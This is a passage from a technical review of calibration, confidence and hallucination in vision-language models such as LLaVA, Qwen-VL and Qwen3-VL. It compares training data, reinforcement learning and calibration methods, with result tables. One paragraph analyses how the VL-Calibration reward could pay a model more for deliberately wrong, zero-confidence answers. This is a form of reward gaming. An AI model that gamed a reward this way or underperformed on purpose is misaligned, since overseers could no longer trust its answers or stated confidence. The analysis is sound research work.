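Visual instruction data often contain details that the model can't check against the image. For the original LLaVA, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning from existing captions and the positions of labelled objects, without access to the images. LLaVA-1.5's training data still include 158,000 of these examples.

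Suppose a table in a photograph is so small that the encoder's output doesn't reveal whether it has a fork on it, and 80% of the training descriptions of such tables mention a fork. The loss is lowest when the model gives "fork" a probability of 80%. If 80% of the tables really have forks, the model is calibrated, even though it can't tell which ones do. If GPT-4 added forks that weren't there and only half the tables have them, the 80% still matches the training text but is 30 percentage points too high for the images. In both cases, a model that always writes its most likely token will mention a fork every time, without hedging.

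Liu and colleagues found that hallucination, here the description of things that aren't in the image, fell significantly when they raised the input resolution to 448 × 448 pixels. Many researchers had blamed hallucination on errors in the instruction data. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can tolerate a few such errors, but learns to hallucinate when too many of the details in its training text are too fine for it to detect in the image.

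The 13-billion-parameter model's scores rose by only 0.2 to 0.5 points at the higher resolution on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a particular object is in the image. POPE may be a poor test of the claim, which is about detailed descriptions, because whole objects are often visible at low resolution. The paper gives no hallucination rate for detailed descriptions.

Instruction data can contain hallucinations even when the model writing it has access to the image. *VIGC* (2023) used a VLM to generate instruction data and found hallucination in 66% of cases in a test on 100 images. A second step that corrected the text against the image reduced this to 10%. The paper lists three causes: errors of perception, objects that often appear together in the training data, and long answers in which the model relies increasingly on its own earlier words.

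A lack of negative examples can also make a model say "yes" too often. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. *CIEM* (2023) found a similar bias in InstructBLIP, another early VLM. After tuning on LLaVA's data, the model recognized over 90% of what was in the images but also accepted many things that weren't there. The version without this tuning had the same problem, so the LLaVA data may have preserved the bias rather than created it. Training on contrasting pairs of questions reduced the bias.

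### Adding unanswerable questions

Instruction data usually supply an answer to every question, so a model has few chances to learn when to decline. Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-13B nearly 21,000 multiple-choice questions about news from after its release, and it answered all of them. When the prompt told it to say if it didn't know, it declined 24% of them. GPT-4o declined 6% of a sample of 1,000 without this instruction and 70% with it. On VizWiz, a set of questions from visually impaired people, LLaVA-1.5 recognized 11.1% of the unanswerable questions by default and 67.8% when the prompt offered "Unanswerable" as a reply, so it already had part of this ability but didn't use it without the prompt.

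In *Certainly Uncertain*, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) changed the training data. They created 178,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and paired each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one. For some pairs, they removed an object from the image and kept the question about that object. For others, they had GPT-4 write questions that no one could answer from the image, such as what will happen next.

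They then tuned Qwen-VL-Chat on this data, on LLaVA's instruction data or on both. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they repeated visual instruction tuning, either replacing the original data with the new data or combining the two. They measured confidence with a version of P(True) that uses "yes" and "no". They computed accuracy on all the test questions but ECE only on the unanswerable ones.

| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy | ECE |
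|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | No further tuning | 63.9% | 0.79 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | LLaVA data | 62.6% | 0.68 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | New data | 78.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Both | 79.7% | 0.37 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA data | 48.6% | 0.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | New data | 78.3% | 0.41 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Both | 79.5% | 0.64 |

For Qwen-VL-Chat, this is good evidence that the content of the data matters, because the same tuning method helped far more with the new questions than with LLaVA's. The objective mattered too, since DPO on pairs made from the new data left ECE at 0.78.

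The last row is harder to interpret, because accuracy rose by 31 points but ECE stayed about the same. With an overall accuracy of 79.5%, the model must have been right on at least 59% of the unanswerable questions. Overconfidence can then contribute at most 0.41 to its ECE, so underconfidence must contribute at least 0.23. The model had learned to write "I don't know", but often gave a low probability to that answer being correct.

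LLaVA's calibration improved most when it was trained on the new data alone, but its accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of image questions, then fell from 76.9% to 50.0%. With both datasets, accuracy was 77.4%. The effects on hallucination were also mixed. LLaVA's hallucination rate on one test fell from 51% to 45% with both datasets, while Qwen-VL-Chat's score on another test, AMBER, worsened from 87.7 to 81.3 with the new data alone. Chandu and colleagues report ECE only for unanswerable questions, so we can't tell from it whether training on refusals also made the models too doubtful about things they could see.

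In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead vary how clearly the relevant object appears. They add different amounts of noise to that part of the image and train the model to state lower confidence when the noise is stronger, first with supervised tuning and then with preference tuning. This links stated confidence to visual evidence. But the amount of noise isn't the same as the chance of an error, because the model may recognize a familiar object through heavy noise and fail to recognize a rare one without any.

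### Newer models

Later studies mostly compare finished VLMs, which makes it harder to attribute miscalibration to the addition of vision. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) measured stated confidence in many such models and found most miscalibrated, typically overconfident, though OpenAI's o3 was consistently well calibrated. Models trained to reason about images had lower ECEs than instruct models on two mathematics tests, although accuracy was similar. These models also differ in developer, size and training data, so the lower ECEs may not be due to the reasoning training.

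Newer VLMs are still miscalibrated despite their high accuracy on images. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE for stated confidence of 0.432 for the released 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 0.402 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The models' confidence also depended less on how well they described the image than on how well they reasoned or answered. These errors are much larger than LLaVA's on MMBench, but Chen and colleagues measured LLaVA's using token probabilities rather than stated confidence, so the figures don't show that newer VLMs are worse calibrated.

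Newer models also go through more training stages. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) reports that RLVR worsened the calibration of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on every multimodal test it used, so a finished model's miscalibration may come from reinforcement learning as well as from visual training. Repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment on a current model would require checkpoints saved after connector training, after joint training on images and text, and after instruction tuning. Testing each checkpoint on the same questions, with and without the image, would also show how much of its confidence depends on the image.

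## Reinforcement learning in vision-language models: Qwen3-VL

Developers apply the same preference tuning and reinforcement learning to VLMs as to text models. The objectives don't depend on whether the prompt contains an image, so the reasons to expect overconfidence in text models also apply to VLMs. But *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a VLM's confidence should also respond to the quality of the visual evidence. Experiments on text alone can't test whether it does.

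### Before and after a single stage

Few studies measure a VLM immediately before and after one of these stages. The most direct result for RLVR is in *Scaling with Confidence*, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B's calibration got worse on every multimodal test.

*Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct and MedGemma 1.5, a medical VLM, on questions about medical images. Afterwards, the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers were right. The relationship may have been just as weak before training, so this result doesn't show that GRPO caused the problem. Xie and colleagues cite Damani and colleagues and Ma and colleagues for the general claim that reinforcement learning harms calibration, but both groups studied text models.

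The closest thing to a before-and-after test of DPO is an experiment by Chandu and colleagues, in which DPO barely changed Qwen-VL-Chat's ECE on unanswerable questions. But their preference pairs taught the model when to decline a question, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary preference tuning. The effect of ordinary preference tuning on a VLM's confidence therefore has to be inferred from text models such as Zephyr and from finished VLMs that have been through several training stages.

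### Reasoning models and instruct models

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* found lower ECEs for reasoning models than for instruct models. Most of its comparisons are between unrelated models, but it also includes two versions of Kimi-VL, an open model from Moonshot AI. One is an instruct model, and the other, Thinking, reasons at length before answering.

| Test | Accuracy, Instruct → Thinking | ECE, Instruct → Thinking | Accuracy + ECE |
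|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 38.7% → 45.2% | 0.492 → 0.433 | 87.9% → 88.5% |
| VideoMMMU, perception | 72.3% → 62.0% | 0.203 → 0.343 | 92.6% → 96.3% |
| VideoMMMU, comprehension | 41.7% → 55.1% | 0.488 → 0.371 | 90.5% → 92.2% |
| VideoMMMU, adaptation | 30.7% → 32.6% | 0.571 → 0.553 | 87.8% → 87.9% |
| MathVista | 42.6% → 46.7% | 0.482 → 0.475 | 90.8% → 94.2% |
| MathVision | 28.3% → 30.5% | 0.612 → 0.598 | 89.5% → 90.3% |

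The Thinking version had a lower ECE in five of the six rows. But its value in the last column, which is the average confidence if a model is overconfident at every level, was higher in all six. Its ECE seems to have been lower because it was right more often, not because it was more cautious. On the perception questions, its accuracy was lower and its ECE was higher.

The best results came from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can work with the image while they reason. On MathVision, o3 had an ECE of 0.111 and o4-mini had 0.327, although their accuracies were similar (56.0% and 52.4%), so reasoning with images can't fully explain o3's good calibration. The cause can't be identified from what OpenAI has published about how it trained the two models.

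The same study used IsoBench, a test that presents each problem both as a picture and as text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.200 with text and 0.431 with pictures. Its accuracy with pictures was 53.7%, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97%. o3's ECE was low in both forms, at 0.081 with text and 0.037 with pictures.

### Separate ratings for seeing and reasoning

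Xiao and colleagues propose VL-Calibration, a method that trains a VLM to give one confidence rating for its perception of the image and another for its reasoning. They applied it to the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL-Instruct. Alibaba had already put these models through supervised tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning, although Xiao and colleagues call them base models. The models' initial miscalibration therefore reflects all of these stages together, so the experiment tests whether VL-Calibration reduces miscalibration but can't show which stage caused it.

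The researchers trained the models with GRPO on 12,000 visual reasoning questions, drawing eight responses to each. The model describes the image, reasons, answers, and then rates its visual confidence v and its reasoning confidence r from 0 to 10. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, its confidence in the answer is their harmonic mean:

c = 2vr / (v + r).

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower rating. If the model is sure of its reasoning (r = 1) but doubts what it saw (v = 0.2), c is 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.6. The main reward is

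correctness − 2(c − correctness)² − 0.4(v − target)².

The last term needs a target for visual confidence, but the training data don't record whether each description of an image is right. Xiao and colleagues estimate this from two properties of the model's token probabilities:

- Dependence on the image: how much the probabilities change when random patches covering 80% of the image are hidden. If "red" is just as likely without most of the image, the model probably guessed it.
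- Certainty: how low the entropy is at each token of the description.

They take the logarithm of the ratio between the change and the entropy, then rescale it relative to the other responses in the same training batch. This estimate separated right descriptions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.746 in a test on 1,500 descriptions by the 4B model, graded by Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Because of the rescaling, a description with average certainty for its batch gets a target of 0.5, whether 10% or 90% of the batch's descriptions are accurate. The target therefore isn't a probability of being right. Training can teach the model which descriptions are more doubtful than others, but not how often its descriptions are right.

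The weight of 2 on the squared error also means that the model can sometimes earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. In RLCR, where this weight is 1, an answer with some chance of being right always earns more on average than a deliberately wrong one. With a weight of 2, and leaving aside the visual term, an answer that is right with probability p earns 2p² − p on average if the model states the confidence that maximizes its reward. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is more whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. At 40%, for example, the best answer earns −0.08. Accuracy rose in training, so the model doesn't seem to have exploited this on a large scale.

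### How much did calibration improve?

These are averages over 13 tests. RLCR was the strongest of the other methods that Xiao and colleagues retrained on the same data.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| After RLCR | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| After VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
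| After RLCR | 73.1% | 0.171 | 0.670 |
| After VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* repeats the results for ten of these tests, on which average ECE fell from 0.432 to 0.116 in the 4B model and from 0.402 to 0.081 in the 8B model.

The ECE figures for the original models are doubtful. Xiao and colleagues describe the original 4B model as severely overconfident, but a model that is overconfident at every confidence level can't have an ECE above its error rate. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, this model was wrong 48.6% of the time and had an ECE of 0.773, so at least 0.287 of that ECE must come from underconfidence. ECE was higher than the error rate on two of the 13 tests for the 4B model and six for the 8B model. My guess is that missing confidence ratings were counted as zero, which could produce this pattern. In a separate comparison over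 ten tests, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* gives the original 8B model an ECE of 0.275 instead of 0.402. The true improvement may therefore be much smaller than the headline figures.

The comparison with RLCR is more reliable. In the 4B model, VL-Calibration had an ECE 0.069 lower than RLCR's, while its accuracy was only 2.3 points higher. The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time:

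| Training of the 4B model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one rating | 70.4% | 0.167 |
| Two ratings, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.164 |
| Two ratings, with the visual target | 71.5% | 0.121 |
| Also with heavier penalties for doubtful visual tokens in wrong responses | 72.7% | 0.098 |

Asking for two ratings made almost no difference by itself. Most of the improvement came from training the visual rating toward a target, even though the target is crude.

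Calibration improved much less on other kinds of question. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* also tested the models on GQA, which has questions about everyday scenes, and on MM-Vet, which mixes several visual skills. After VL-Calibration, the 4B model's ECE rose slightly, from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA and from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet. The 8B model's ECE fell, but only to 0.246 and 0.344. AUROC changed by no more than 0.012 in any of the four comparisons, whereas it had risen by more than 0.2 on the original tests. The training appears to have improved the models' confidence estimates mainly on problems like those it included.

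### Confident errors

Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,000 responses by hand to see what problems remained after training. Visual hallucination, where the model reported details that weren't in the image or misread details that were, was the main cause of wrong answers with a combined confidence above 0.40. The rest came from flawed reasoning and from relying on prior expectations instead of the image. Right answers with low confidence came mostly from images whose important details were hard to see.

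This suggests that perception is still the weaker part of the model's self-assessment, although 0.40 is a low threshold for a "confident" error. A calibrated model is wrong on 55% of the answers to which it gives 45% confidence, so some of these errors don't indicate miscalibration. Limiting the review to wrong answers with confidence above 0.8 would better show the errors most likely to mislead a user.

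### Does confidence depend on the written reasoning?

A model can have a low ECE without checking its work if it learns roughly how often it is right on each kind of question. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tests for this with two versions of a trajectory-grounding score (TGS). The trajectory is the model's description of the image, its reasoning and its answer.

TGS-self is the model's average confidence when it can read its own description and reasoning, minus its average confidence when the researchers block access to them. If the averages are 0.85 and 0.60, the score is 0.25. The model can see the image, the question and the answer in both cases.

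TGS-pair compares confidence in a sound trajectory with confidence in a copy that contains one error. The error may be in the description (seven bars in a chart that has five), in a step of the reasoning, or in the final answer. If confidence is 0.80 for the sound version and 0.74 for the flawed one, the score for that pair is 0.06. The researchers average the scores over about 18,000 pairs for each type of error, and then over the three types.

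| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 4B after VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B after VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

A model can use its own reasoning and still have a TGS-self near zero, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model ignores its reasoning. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 questions and gives 60% confidence to every answer when it can't see its reasoning. If seeing the reasoning let it give 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one, its average confidence would still be 60% and its TGS-self would be zero. Any model that is calibrated both with and without its reasoning must score zero, because its average confidence equals its accuracy in each case. A fall in TGS-self after calibration training is therefore not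 evidence of harm.

TGS-pair is better evidence, particularly for errors in the answer. When the error is in the description or the reasoning, the final answer is still correct, so confidence that depends only on the answer should change little. But swapping a right answer for a wrong one should lower confidence sharply. The calibrated 8B model's average score across the three error types was 0.065. Unless the scores for the other two types were negative, this swap lowered its confidence by at most 3 × 0.065 = 0.195, or about 20 points, which is small for a change from right to wrong. The errors weren't always obvious, though. InternVL3.5-8B, another VLM, identified the wrong answer in only 72.8% of a sample of pairs, where chance is 50%.

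Two further experiments in the paper are less convincing:

- The researchers replaced the model's description of the image with another one and checked whether the distribution of its confidence changed. It stayed almost the same in about 40% of cases for the original 4B model and in 82% to 90% after VL-Calibration. But the replacements were rewordings that still matched the image, so confidence had no reason to change.
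- They measured confidence just before and just after the model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck". It moved by no more than two points in 78.5% of cases for the original 4B model and 49.0% after VL-Calibration, with no general fall. A model may recheck a step and find it correct, so confidence needn't fall. VL-Calibration also made confidence more responsive here, which doesn't fit the claim that calibration training weakens its link to the reasoning.

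These tests support the claim that the model's confidence depends only weakly on what it has written. But none of them changes the image, so its confidence could still depend on the image.

### Missing, degraded and swapped images

Xiao and colleagues did test the effect of the image. They removed the pictures from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, and compared average confidence with and without them:

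| Model | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| After RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| After VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

The original model was nearly 70% confident in its answers about pictures it couldn't see. After VL-Calibration, its confidence depended strongly on whether there was a picture. But detecting a missing picture is easy and requires no judgement about what a picture shows.

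Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, adding increasing noise to only the part of the image that contained the evidence for the answer. Accuracy fell sharply, but average confidence hardly moved, whereas confidence did fall in the noise experiment by Chen and colleagues. Du and colleagues averaged confidence over all the tokens of a written solution, and most of those tokens follow from the text before them rather than from the image.

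They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,936 questions, each with a clean and a noisy version of its image. As well as rewarding right answers and correct formatting, they added

α tanh(β × (C − C′)) + (2 × correctness − 1) × C,

where C is confidence with the clean image and C′ with the noisy one (the second term uses a rescaled C). They measured confidence with the same token-level score as Li and colleagues, which is higher when the model is more certain. The table shows how far the score moved from its value on clean MathVision images, along with ECE.

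| Image | Change in confidence, before → after training | ECE, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.646 → 0.622 |
| Noisy | −0.32 → −1.39 | 0.662 → 0.638 |
| Partly covered | −0.24 → −1.13 | 0.662 → 0.651 |
| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 → −1.29 | 0.650 → 0.642 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 → −0.86 | 0.654 → 0.631 |

Training made the model's confidence several times more sensitive to image damage, including kinds not used in training, but the model remained severely miscalibrated. On clean images, ECE fell by 2.4 percentage points, while accuracy on MathVision rose by 3.4. That gain in accuracy is enough to explain the lower ECE without any drop in confidence.

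This follows from how the reward is calculated. Its first term encourages any gap in confidence between the two images, even if the model can still answer correctly from the noisy one. The second term is linear in confidence, like the PPO-C reward, so it favours full confidence in any answer more likely to be right than wrong. *SAVOR* (2026), another method for training VLMs with GRPO, avoids this with a Brier penalty.

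Noise and covered areas also make an image look unusual, so a model could learn to lower its confidence when an image looks damaged. Xie and colleagues avoid this by replacing the image with another real one. For example, they might ask the same question about scans from two patients for whom the right answers differ. They keep only cases where the model is right about the original image and wrong about the replacement, then count how often its confidence is higher for the original. A score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't respond to the swap in either direction, and 1 means it always falls when the new image makes the model wrong. A stricter version keeps only cases where the model gives the same answer to both images, so a change in confidence can't come from a change in the answer.

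Their own method leaves the VLM unchanged after GRPO and trains small networks to predict from its internal vectors whether the answer is right. These predictions separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence did. As in the text models, some information about errors seems to remain in the model after reinforcement learning without being reflected in its stated confidence. Applying the image-swap test to Qwen3-VL before and after plain RLVR would show whether RLVR weakens the link between confidence and the image or the link was already weak.
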